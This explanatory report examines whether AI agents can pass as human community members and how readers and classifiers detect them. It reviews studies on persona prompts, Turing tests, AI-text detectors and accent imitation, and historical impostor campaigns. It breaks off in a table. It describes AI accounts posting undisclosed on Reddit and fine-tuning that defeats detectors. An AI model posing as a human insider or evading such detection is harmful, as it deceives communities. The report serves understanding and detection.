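# Whether AI agents can pass as community insiders, and how communities detect them

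## What passing as an insider means, and who tries it

A shibboleth is a word, custom or habit that distinguishes a group's members from outsiders. The term comes from chapter 12 of the Book of Judges in the Hebrew Bible. The men of Gilead had defeated the tribe of Ephraim and held the fords of the Jordan, which the surviving Ephraimites had to cross to get home. In the text given in *The Origins of “Shibboleth” in Judges 12*, the guards first asked each man whether he was an Ephraimite. If he said no, they told him to say "shibboleth". They killed anyone who said "sibboleth". According to the Bible, forty-two thousand Ephraimites died.

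Asking a man whether he was an Ephraimite was useless because he could easily lie, but his pronunciation of "shibboleth" was harder to fake. Gary Rendsburg's entry *shibboleth* in the Encyclopedia of Hebrew Language and Linguistics (2013) follows the view that the Gileadites began the word with a "th" sound that the Ephraimites' dialect lacked. People who lack that sound tend to replace it with "s", as Germans often do in English. Other scholars dispute the details, since no related language has a matching word for "stream" to support the theory, and they propose different pronunciations of the "sh". Either way, the test worked because a Gileadite could say the word without effort, an Ephraimite could not learn a new consonant on the spot, and the guard could hear the difference at once. But the test only showed where a man had grown up talking, so it would have missed an Ephraimite raised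 in Gilead, and it might have wrongly caught a Gileadite with missing front teeth.

Online communities face the same problem with less evidence, because members often see only text. A community is a group of people who share a practice, an interest or a way of life and recognise one another as belonging, such as nurses, speakers of a dialect or the regulars of an aquarium forum. An insider is someone members accept as one of them because of shared practice, experience or standing. Everyone else is an outsider. An outsider passes when members accept them as an insider for practice, experience or standing they do not have. A cue is any observable feature that members use to judge whether someone belongs.

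In *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon calls a person who passes in this way a social mimic. His examples range from a minor with a fake driver's license to a Tutsi who pretended to be a Hutu to escape the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, so passing is not always wrong.

The impostors in those examples are all people, but an impostor can now also be a program. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict text, which lets it produce text. Prompting means giving the model instructions or sample text, which changes its answers but not the model itself. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as one person's messages, until it writes that way by default. An AI agent is a language model set up to act over time, for example by reading threads and posting from an account. To look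 for impostors, communities use classifiers, which are programs that sort texts or accounts into classes such as human and AI.

### Human, member, or one particular person

People who say that an AI "passes" may mean any of three different achievements: passing as human, as a member of some group, or as a particular known person.

The familiar test of passing as human is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and must decide which is which. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues recount in *Who are you?* (2026) that the original players were a woman and a man pretending to be one, so the game began as a test of passing as a member of a group. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. Jones and Bergen ran this three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to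 adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than chance. Without the persona prompt, participants recruited online could not reliably tell the models tested from people, but undergraduates could.

Judith Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* calls passing as a member category deception. Donath studied Usenet, a network of text discussion groups, in the mid-1990s. In one of her cases, a self-described college junior asked a motorcycle group whether a Kawasaki ZX11, a very powerful machine, would make a good first bike. He said his father would pay and that he had heard the bike needed a turbo kit. Nobody doubted that a human had written the post, but most readers decided that he was a troll, someone who poses as a legitimate participant in order to start a fight. Several pointed out that a college student ought to be posting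 from a university address. One reader worried that the question might be sincere, and the group never found out for certain.

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could pass as a particular person. It took ten years of one volunteer's private messages and used several methods to make the model answer questions as that volunteer. Judges then ranked the simulated answers and the real one by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked the answers from one of the methods above the real ones. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years judged the same answers and most often put the real ones first. The study had only twelve judges, and its model was small and far weaker than the best of 2026, so the friends' advantage may since have shrunk.

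Friends can also fail to spot an imitator. Wellyanto and colleagues had groups of three friends play a version of Turing's game in which one friend imitated another and the third had to identify the real one. The third friend succeeded in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. Those who chose wrong were still 72% confident on average. However, the rules barred off-topic personal questions, which a suspicious friend would ask.

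On a motorcycle forum, an account can pass as a human, a rider, or a particular person, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at another. A chatty account that tells a beginner to buy a racing bike may pass as human but not as a rider. An account that gives sound advice in obviously machine-made prose may still pass as a rider, because members can suppose that a real rider had a program write up his notes. Someone who imitates a regular's brother, known to hate motorcycles, can pass as that brother without passing as a rider. The only impossible combination is passing as a particular person while failing to pass as human.

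### Who is behind the account

Impostor accounts also differ in who runs them and in what the members do not know.

| Account | Who runs it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider posing as a member | A person acting for himself | That he lacks the practice, experience or standing he claims |
| Undercover agent | A person whom an institution has placed in the group under a false identity | His real identity and the institution |
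| Sockpuppet | Someone who has another account | That the same person runs both |
| Simple bot | Someone with a script that follows fixed rules | Sometimes nothing; otherwise, that nobody is typing |
| AI agent | A person or organisation that has set a language model to read and post | Unless disclosed, that a program writes the posts, and who set it up |

The rows can overlap. One operator may run a dozen AI agents, each of which is then also a sockpuppet. The operator may also belong to an institution, as when University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. A person can run many identities without AI. Donath quotes a Usenet reader whose list of blocked names had passed ten kilobytes, about half of it one man's aliases.

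A genuine member who posts with AI help is a harder case. Suppose a nurse with twenty years on the ward writes in her second language and has a language model rewrite her posts. She is not passing, since she is what members take her for. A reader or classifier that looks for machine-made prose may still flag her, or may find the mixture hard to classify. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a paper on how people judge one another from written messages, notes that text which is part human and part AI is especially difficult to detect. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes earlier work in which suspicion alone led readers to mistrust the owners of profiles they thought were AI-written, though only where AI and human profiles appeared side by side. Her use of AI matters little if the community wants to know whether she is really a nurse, but it breaks the rules if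 members must write their own words. Communities often have not decided which of these they care about.

### Why a cue works, and when it stops working

Donath sorts signals by how hard they are to fake. An assessment signal requires the trait it advertises, such as a stag's big horns, which take strength to carry. A conventional signal is linked to its trait by custom. Anyone can wear a T-shirt that reads "Gold's Gym Powerlifter", and if enough weak people do, the shirt stops indicating strength.

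She took the idea from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, whose handicap principle holds that signals are honest because they are costly to produce. That explanation was influential but is wrong, as Penn and Számadó (2019) argue at length in *The Handicap Principle*. A signal is kept honest by costing a cheat enough more than an honest sender that only the honest sender finds it worthwhile. The honest sender may bear no cost at all, just as the Gileadites bore none in pronouncing a word of their own dialect.

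Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the two explanations against each other in a laboratory game with 196 students in Budapest. A sender of high or low quality chose a strong or weak signal, and a receiver who could not see the sender's quality decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints to the sender. In the conditions designed to favour honesty, switching to the strong signal cost a high-quality sender an extra 200 forints and a low-quality sender an extra 1,500, so only the high-quality sender gained by switching. They separately varied whether high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, sent it free or received money for it. The difference in switching costs between the two types of sender affected honesty far more than the price high-quality senders paid. Communication stayed very honest as long as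 that difference remained, even when high-quality senders received money for the strong signal.

A cue protects a community only while it is harder for an impostor to produce than for a member. It keeps impostors out altogether only if the burden of faking it also outweighs what they stand to gain.

A cue can lose that protection quickly. In April 2023 the job site Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a cover letter to fit any job post at one click. Before then, a letter that picked up the details of the post was a sign that the applicant had read it and made an effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed more than five million applications from that year in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and found that the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers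 could not tell which were which. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not explain the whole drop, but either way good letters now took little effort to write. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site instead, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%.

Checking newcomers also takes effort, and Fearon's model shows how that limits a group's defence. Say that investigating a newcomer takes effort *d*, that missing an impostor does harm *l*, measured on the same scale, and that an impostor survives investigation with probability *p*. Investigating is worthwhile only when the share of impostors among those who claim membership exceeds *d* / (*l*(1 − *p*)). If *d* is 1, *l* is 20 and *p* is one half, the threshold is 10%. Where the group checks some claimants and lets others through, the share of impostors settles at that threshold.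 If there were more impostors, the group would check more often and deter some, and if there were fewer, it would check less. So in this range, the impostors' eagerness to get in affects how often the group has to check but not how many impostors it ends up with.

If imitation improved until nine in ten impostors survived a check, and the other numbers stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 50%. A sensible group would then check claimants only if at least half were fake. The model favors checking in one respect, because it assumes that an investigation always clears a real member. Donath found that Usenet groups that had suffered from trolls met honest, naive questions from newcomers with angry accusations.

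### Four kinds of cue

Communities rely on four kinds of cues, which differ in what an impostor needs to fake them. The first is form of speech, which covers accent, dialect, slang, spelling and punctuation. An impostor could perhaps pick up a spelling habit in an afternoon, but an accent takes years. In one hacker group that Donath followed, would-be hackers wrote "kewl" for "cool" and capitalized letters at random, and experienced members treated these habits as signs of a pretender. People rely heavily on this kind of evidence. When Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed their players, most groups mentioned word choice and quirks such as typos and emojis, while few mentioned values or preferences.

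Answers from experience draw on what a person learned by doing something, such as what goes wrong in the second week of keeping a saltwater tank. They are harder to copy than slang, but some outsiders become fluent in a group's talk without taking part in its practice. Sociologists call this fluency interactional expertise.

Reactions and norms concern what members find funny or rude and how they treat each other. In the wedding groups Donath studied, people softened their advice with phrases like "in my opinion", but an account named Ultimatego declared that balloons were vulgar and that only engraved invitations were acceptable. Donath thinks the group might have tolerated a stern etiquette expert if the account had kept up that persona, but it slipped into name-calling.

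The last kind is record and ties, meaning what an account has done over time and who in the group will vouch for it. Members of the motorcycle group could sign with a number from its club, the Denizens of Doom, but applicants had to know who was who to get one. An impostor can also build a record, but this takes time, as it does for an honest newcomer.

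## Whether AI posts can be told from human posts

Most research on AI posts has tested only whether they pass as human, which readers can judge without knowing anything about nursing or motorcycles.

### Real and generated threads side by side

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed people discussions that looked fairly close to those on a real forum. They took Reddit posts from December 2023 on everyday subjects such as food, health and relationships, along with their comments, and had a language model recreate each discussion one comment at a time. The human and AI versions had the same usernames, profile pictures and pattern of replies, and their comments were roughly the same length, so only the wording differed. Participants saw both versions side by side in Reddit's page layout and chose the one they thought was human.

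The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and prompted both simply to behave like Reddit users. Of the 1,205 judgments made by the 203 participants who passed attention checks, 61% were correct. Participants picked out the human thread 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama.

Guessing would score 50%, so these figures overstate how often participants recognised the human thread. If participants either recognised it or guessed at random, an overall score of 61% means that they recognised it in 22% of cases and guessed in the other 78%, getting half of those right. By the same calculation, they recognised it in 32% of cases against GPT-4o and 12% against Llama.

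Choosing between two threads, people would be wrong half the time if the imitation were perfect, and neither model quite reached that rate. Bouleimen and colleagues compare the 39% error rate with a 30% threshold that people often treat as the pass mark for Turing's test. That threshold is a poor yardstick because, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out, Turing gave the figure in a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the criterion of his game.

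Participants saw the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of a thread, and length made no significant difference overall to their accuracy. The researchers had expected longer threads to be easier to judge because they give a model more chances to make a mistake. Participants did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but at sixteen they fell back to roughly chance, and the researchers suggest that people may lose focus in a long thread. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence for a peak at eight, so the safer conclusion is that more text did not reliably help.

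Afterwards, participants described how they had spotted the AI threads, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time. More than four fifths mentioned style, describing the AI comments as too formal or polished, too polite, short on slang and typos, or lacking in sarcasm and humour. According to the paper's text, tone was the most common of these complaints, at 49%, but its table lists that figure for formality. About half of the 58 mentioned content, saying the AI commenters agreed with each other too much, explained too much, and offered no real opinions or personal stories.

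Some also said the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had matched the word counts. The researchers suspect the AI comments felt long because they had less content in the same number of words.

However, these 58 people may not have been unusually skilled. Each participant judged about six pairs, so scoring 80% required five correct answers. If all 203 participants had a 61% chance of being right on every pair, about 51 would have reached that score by luck. The answers from the 58 are a reasonable list of what people noticed, but they do not show that noticing those things makes someone a good judge.

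Participants saw human and AI versions of a thread side by side, which made the test easier than spotting AI posts on a real forum. It was harder in other ways, because they could not question the suspect, look through the account's old posts, or compare the writing with how the forum's regulars talk. The researchers recruited them through an online site and did not select them for belonging to the communities whose threads they read. The models were already ageing when the study ran, and are far behind those of late 2026. No published test seems to have asked forum members to judge posts by 2026 models on their own forum.

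In *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), 250 people labelled individual tweets on subjects such as abortion, Brexit and climate change as human or AI. They were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning generally makes AI posts harder for both readers and classifiers to tell from human ones, though not for every model.

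### Signs that mislead readers

People are bad at telling AI posts from human ones partly because they trust the wrong signs. Before ChatGPT, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) examined how people judged self-presentations, short texts in which people describe themselves to strangers. Readers took words about family and first-person pronouns as evidence of a human writer, but the AI texts contained just as many. A program that used such signs could therefore produce text that readers found "more human than human". The models of that time are long obsolete, but later studies found readers making similar mistakes.

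*Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* describes a more recent test of whether people can tell AI health advice from that of professionals. The researchers took questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit group whose moderators verify the medical professionals who answer, and paired the professionals' replies with replies from GPT-3.5. They showed 252 people in Britain three replies each, on diabetes for about half the people and on back pain for the rest. On average, the back pain group judged 2.02 of the three correctly and the diabetes group 1.42, which is slightly worse than guessing.

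Participants' comments suggest why the AI diabetes replies were harder to identify. Twenty-nine comments on those replies mentioned emotional warmth, compared with one on the AI back pain replies. One participant wrote of "a closeness and a certain intimacy to the language used". The back pain replies struck people as more generic and repetitive, which made them easier to identify. However, the study used only three AI replies for each condition, so three unusually warm replies could account for the difference, and diabetes may not be a harder subject in general.

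Warmth can therefore suggest either a model or a human. In the Reddit threads, people spotted the models because their posts were too polite and agreeable, but in the health advice, people took sympathy as proof that the writer was human. A reader who relies on warmth needs to know how people on that forum normally talk.

### Practice, knowledge and questions

Frequently using language models for writing does seem to help people recognize AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to label articles as human or AI and explain each decision. The four who seldom or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles, but also about 52% of the human ones, so their labels barely distinguished the two. They still rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5.

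Five other people, who regularly used language models to write or edit, read the same articles and flagged 93% of the AI texts and about 4% of the human ones as AI-written. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had altered to escape detection. The researchers gave them no training and did not tell them which answers were right.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people made more mistakes. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structure, such as vaguely optimistic endings.

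But that knowledge can go out of date. One of the five readers did well until the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, a newer model that none of the five had seen. This reader then caught 5 of 30 AI articles, and none of the 30 that the researchers had altered to sound more human, having relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four still did well, so the majority vote remained accurate.

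It is unclear how far this carries over to forums. The texts were non-fiction articles of up to a thousand words, and Russell and colleagues say they cannot make claims about social media posts. A two-line comment may have neither an overused word nor an ending. There were also only five experienced readers, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly.

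The health study found no sign that knowing the subject also helps. Half of its participants had the condition in question or lived with someone who did, and they identified the author no better than the others. A short training exercise with annotated examples of AI text made no detectable difference either. But the study was a weak test of insider knowledge, because someone who knows what it is like to have diabetes may not know how doctors on r/AskDocs write.

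Readers can also pool their judgments, as members of the Reddit group r/RealOrAI do to decide whether an image or video is real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) found that the group's collective verdict was right 72% of the time on posts where the submitter knew the answer. When the group was wrong, it more often called real media fake than the reverse, and this bias grew over the year.

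Taking a majority vote helps much only if the individual judges are well above chance. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study individually caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles, and their majority vote caught 99%. Five readers who were each right only 54% of the time, like those who judged the fine-tuned tweets, would reach about 57% by voting, even if their errors were independent.

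None of the participants in these studies could ask questions, but those in two other studies could. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games where the partner was a language model. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had a persona prompt.

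So a few minutes of conversation with a stranger is not enough to expose a good model. But the players and interrogators were only trying to find out whether their partner was human. They had no shared hobby to ask about, whereas a member of an aquarium forum can ask a suspected AI what happened to its tank.

### What classifiers catch

Classifiers can find patterns that readers miss. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained a separate classifier for each model on equal numbers of human and AI replies. The classifiers sorted at least 85% of replies correctly for every model in its usual set-up. When the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more lifelike, the classifiers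 were still right about roughly 70 to 80% of the time.

Emotional tone was the most persistent difference between the models' replies and people's. A score for toxicity, or how abusive a text is, was among the most useful features for telling them apart on all three platforms. The models were too nice, as some of Bouleimen and colleagues' participants had also noticed. Word length and reply length also helped, as did the use of hashtags and emojis on X. Replies on X were the hardest to classify. Fine-tuning had mixed effects in this study and made some models easier to detect. All but one of the models were small, so the study provides little evidence about the best models of 2026.

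Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, tested whether a classifier could sort replies to political tweets into three classes: human, written by a prompted model, and written by a fine-tuned version of the same model. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, and has a maximum of 1. On English replies, the best version of the classifier scored 0.80 for the prompted model, but only 0.64 for the fine-tuned model and 0.65 for humans, because it often confused fine-tuned replies with human ones.

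The prompted model used more conjunctions than people did and sounded happier. A crude detector that weighed only which words appeared in each reply scored 0.78 on the model's English posts, close to the best version. So the model's vocabulary still clearly differed from people's, though the study tested only one small model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

These results overstate how well the classifiers would work for a moderator, who does not know which model is behind a suspicious account. Each classifier was trained on posts by the same model it was tested on. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) shows how much this matters. It measured classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random AI post a more suspicious score than a random human post, so guessing gives 0.5. The best one scored 0.97 on posts from the researchers' own collection,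 but none scored above 0.72 on a collection of bot posts from elsewhere, and several were close to guessing.

Dawkins and colleagues found an even steeper drop. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was about 95% accurate on tweets from ordinary GPT-4o and 49% accurate on tweets from the fine-tuned version. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets reached 72% accuracy on them, but the same kind of classifier trained on tweets from ordinary GPT-4o reached only 50.5%. Knowing which company's model an impostor started from would therefore be of little help in detecting it.

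*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied two standard detectors to 223,775 comments from 149 communities. Of the models tested, one detector could reliably detect comments only by GPT-4o, and the other only by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither detector showed that machine-written comments had increased faster in communities devoted to information than in the comparison communities. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the number of comments from models that the detectors miss remains unknown.

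AI accounts may become easier to detect when they mostly talk to each other. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents, over the year from April 2023. They ran a commercial detector on a sample of 100 posts a day, and its confidence that the posts were AI-written rose over time. They suggest that the agents reinforced one another's style, though a change in the models behind the agents could produce the same trend. Agents on a human forum would read mostly human posts, so the finding is more relevant to a group where AI accounts have already taken over than to one with a single AI account.

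### Longer texts and whole accounts

Detection has become very good for longer texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models who had written a document. On more than 36,000 documents, including essays, news, fiction and reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones, the same as Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector whose maker employs one of the researchers. Of 9,687 English documents by human authors, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

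This ability is new. On a smaller sample of the same documents, GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose only 55% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. So a moderator who pasted a post into a chatbot in 2024 and asked whether AI had written it got an answer little better than chance. Asking a chatbot makes much more sense now, at least for long posts.

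But the documents averaged 751 words, far longer than a typical comment. The near-zero false alarm rate on essays and news may not hold for a twenty-word reply, which gives a detector much less to work with. The rate varied even among longer texts. Of 812 recent news articles that Pangram labelled as human, Gemini flagged 0.5%, though some of those may have been AI-written.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models to judge separately who wrote a text and who had the ideas. This distinction matters for the nurse who has a language model rewrite her posts. When a human supplied the ideas and an AI wrote the prose, Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human 99% of the time and the prose as AI 81% of the time. The models treated precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas, and a nurse describing her own ward would presumably include plenty of it.

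Whether a detector should flag a human post edited with AI depends partly on how the detector's maker defines AI text. The benchmarks counted a human text as AI prose if a language model had edited it in any way, and the lightest edits in one collection changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a certain threshold. A moderator who sees the label "AI" needs to know which definition the detector uses.

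A forum account usually has many posts, which give a classifier more evidence than a single post would. If the classifier labels single posts correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 posts from one account will be right about 98% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who writes stiffly tends to do so in every post, so a classifier that mistakes one of her posts for AI writing will probably make the same mistake with the rest.

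## Accent, dialect and slang as signs of membership

Classifiers look for a language model's habits in a text. Members of a community also notice when someone lacks the group's habits, often starting with how the person talks. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Slang is informal vocabulary that people associate with a generation, a scene or a trade, and it changes faster than grammar or pronunciation.

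Accents are hard to fake because people pick them up young and are unaware of most of what they do. Dialect grammar is also hard to fake, because its speakers follow rules they have never had to put into words. A well-known example is the habitual "be" in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many Black Americans. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the sentence "he be walking to school", which means that he regularly walks to school. An outsider who has only overheard the habitual "be" may mistake it for a casual "is" and use it about a man who is crossing the road right now. Outsiders can also misuse other features of AAE, such as dropping forms of "to be" ("she fun") and using several negatives to express one negation.

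Slang is easier to copy because anyone can look up a word, but an outsider may learn it too late or use it with the wrong people.

Writing hides a person's accent unless they respell words to suggest it. Members of an online group therefore have only grammar and vocabulary to judge by, which are weak evidence about any one person. Many Black Americans, for example, do not use African American English or switch in and out of it, and some people who are not Black grew up speaking it.

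### Catching a fake accent

The largest experiments on detecting imitated speech used sound recordings. In *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recruited speakers of seven accents from Britain and Ireland and asked them to read out sentences that bring out the differences between the accents. One sentence, according to the University of Cambridge, was "Hold up those two cooked tea bags". The speakers then imitated recordings of one another's accents, and the researchers kept the six imitations of each accent they found most convincing.

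The listeners were 55 of these speakers and 934 people who joined online. Listeners who spoke one of the seven accents heard 12 clips of it, half of them fake. Everyone else heard one genuine and one fake clip of each accent. The clips lasted about two seconds. Of 12,290 answers, 62.4% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Two seconds of speech gives listeners little to judge by. Goodman and colleagues mention research on the language tests that officials use to check where asylum seekers come from. In that research, Syrian listeners judged whether speakers were authentic with 90 to 100% accuracy.

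People who spoke one of the accents did better than those who did not, though the advantage varied a lot by region. In the table, "outsiders" are people who do not speak the accent in the clip. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the group's true accuracy, according to the researchers' statistical model. The last column comes from a 2025 repeat of the experiment.

| Accent | Outsiders, 2024 | Native speakers, 2024 | Native speakers, 2025 |
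|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | 59–76% | 68–83% | 62–75% |
| Glasgow | 48–71% | 66–85% | 71–81% |
| North-east England | 52–73% | 66–84% | 40–66% |
| Dublin | 46–68% | 62–80% | 71–80% |
| Bristol | 48–70% | 50–75% | 52–78% |
| Received pronunciation | 42–64% | 51–67% | 50–60% |
| Essex | 52–73% | 50–70% | 46–69% |

The middle of the interval for accuracy is about 75% for Belfast and about 60% for both Essex and received pronunciation, the standard British accent. News reports gave a wider range, from near chance in the south of England to 85% in the north and in Ireland, but those figures are the outer ends of the intervals. No region's best estimate was as high as 85%, though Goodman gave roughly that figure for Belfast in a newspaper article quoted in Language Log's *Affected brogue*.

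Goodman and colleagues attribute the pattern to tension between groups. Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow and the north-east have a long history of conflict with the south-east of England, especially London. The researchers suggest that this history led people in those four areas to value their accents as signs of identity and learn to notice outsiders who put them on. London and Essex have looser boundaries, so people there had less reason to learn to spot imitators.

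This may be true, but the study is weak evidence for it. The researchers did not measure tension, and it was not part of either hypothesis they tested. Seven accents are also too few to separate the effect of tension from that of other differences between places like Glasgow and Essex. The researchers checked whether a region's ethnic diversity predicted its scores, but the result was inconclusive.

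The linguist Cynthia Clopper, whom Language Log also quotes, offered a simpler explanation: some accents may be harder to imitate, or have features that listeners notice more easily. Native speakers judged only their own accent, so a high score in Belfast could mean that Belfast listeners are good at spotting fakes or that the Belfast fakes were bad. There were only six fakes per accent, and if listeners would otherwise be guessing, one fake that everybody spots raises the average over 12 clips by about four percentage points.

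The outsiders' scores help to distinguish between the two explanations. Outsiders also did well on the Belfast clips, and may have done just as well as the natives, so Clopper's explanation fits Belfast fairly well. It fits Glasgow, Dublin and the north-east less well, because native speakers there were clearly better than outsiders at judging the same accent. Those accents might still have subtle features that only natives hear, which would give locals an advantage even if history played no part.

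Another possibility is that imitators are good at received pronunciation because nearly everyone in Britain has heard it all their lives. Goodman and colleagues accept that this familiarity may have affected their results.

In a follow-up with the same title, Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test through newspaper websites and collected 28,100 answers from 2,033 people. Overall accuracy fell to about 54.5%, mainly because most of the new listeners spoke none of the seven accents, and most of those whose location was known were in the United States. Listeners from Glasgow and Dublin again did best. Listeners from the north-east lost their advantage, but only five took part.

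Goodman and Foley argue that the new data count against Clopper's kind of explanation. Because speakers of received pronunciation did no better than the large American group, they conclude that nothing peculiar about the Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow accents makes them harder to fake. This does not follow, because testing whether Glasgow fakes are easier to spot requires comparing how the same outsiders do on Glasgow clips and on clips of other accents. The 2024 figures are better evidence for their conclusion, because outsiders did only slightly better on Glasgow clips than on received pronunciation, while Glaswegians did far better.

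Growing up with an accent seems to help people catch imitators, at least in some places, but nobody has shown why. Even the best groups of listeners misjudged about a fifth to a quarter of the two-second clips.

### Fake Black feminists on Twitter

In June 2014, posts with the hashtag #EndFathersDay appeared on Twitter, apparently from Black feminists who wanted to abolish the holiday. Shafiqah Hudson, a freelancer who had been on the site almost since it began, found one of them absurd. According to *The Black Feminists Behind #YourSlipIsShowing, a Campaign Against Twitter Trolls* (Hampton, 2019), its writer was tired of white women "stealing our good black mens". Hudson looked at the profile, which had a photo of a Black woman she had never seen. The account seemed to be two days old.

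Hudson told the podcaster Bridget Todd (2020), in *How Black women tried to save Twitter*, that Black feminists on Twitter did not all get along but knew who everyone was, at least through a friend. When she then searched for the hashtag, she found a set of strangers with new accounts. She asked her followers about them, and someone replied that it looked like the work of 4chan, an anonymous message board.

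The grammar confirmed Hudson's suspicion. She said the impostors consistently misused the habitual "be", often treating it as a kind of future tense. The content raised suspicion too. BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Outing Hundreds Of Twitter Users Believed To Be 4chan Trolls* reproduced a tweet complaining that one suspect had made a beginner's point about social justice in the vocabulary of an advanced course.

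Hudson and another user, @so_treu, began listing suspected accounts under the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing. A Southern aunt might say this in church to a woman whose underskirt is visible, and it can be kind or cutting depending on who says it. Hudson liked that the impostors would miss the nuance.

I'Nasah Crockett, a writer who now goes by Ra'il I'Nasah Kiam, helped trace the accounts to their source. *Raving Amazons* (Crockett, 2014) reports that the organisers had been planning for a year. They meant to pose as Black women and members of other marginalised groups, study how those communities worked, and then turn them against one another. The 4chan comments Crockett reproduces are full of contempt for the women the posters were imitating. That contempt shaped the characters they invented, who were petty, furious and obsessed with white women. Hudson called much of the result "obviously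 racist word salad". Contempt may also explain the bad grammar, since people who despise a group have little patience for learning how its members talk.

The case cannot show that dialect reliably exposes impostors. BuzzFeed News reported that activists believed they had found more than 200 fake accounts, but nobody seems to have established how many of those were fake or how many others escaped notice. An impostor who wrote standard English on an account several years old would have shown none of these signs. The suspicion also harmed real members. In one comment that Crockett reproduces, a 4chan poster was pleased that people would now treat anyone who did not sound like a college-educated white woman as a fake.

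The accounts could also do damage without fooling Black feminists. Crockett says that the aim was to make feminism look like hatred of men, so the audience was people outside the group. Fox News discussed the hashtag as a genuine feminist demand. Hudson thought that most of the people who fell for it already disliked feminists or Black women, and that few of the people she followed were fooled.

Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts to influence American politics, later used the same tactics around the 2016 election, as The Outline notes. Its Facebook page Blacktivist, which posed as the work of Black American activists, had about 360,000 likes when CNN reported on it in September 2017, more than the official Black Lives Matter page. Heber Brown, a Baltimore pastor, had become suspicious in 2016, when the page advertised a march in his city and he did not know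 anyone behind it. Hudson, too, had first noticed that nobody knew the people involved. Likes do not measure how many readers believed the page was genuine, and some may have come from other fake accounts. But a page that shares videos and slogans has few chances to get a dialect wrong, and most of its followers had no reason to ask who ran it.

### Models writing African American English

The 4chan posters wrote African American English (AAE) badly because they knew little of it. A language model has been trained on a great deal of it, though much of that text may be imitation.

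Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, tested how Black Americans judge such text. They showed three models a few real examples of AAE, then had them continue the openings of AAE interview passages and tweets in AAE. The interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a collection of transcribed conversations with AAE speakers. 228 Black American annotators gave 8,654 judgments on the models' continuations and the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated their agreement with various statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for three statements.

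| Who continued the text | Sounds like a Black American: interviews | Sounds like a Black American: tweets | Contains AAE features: interviews | Contains AAE features: tweets | Sounds like mockery: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
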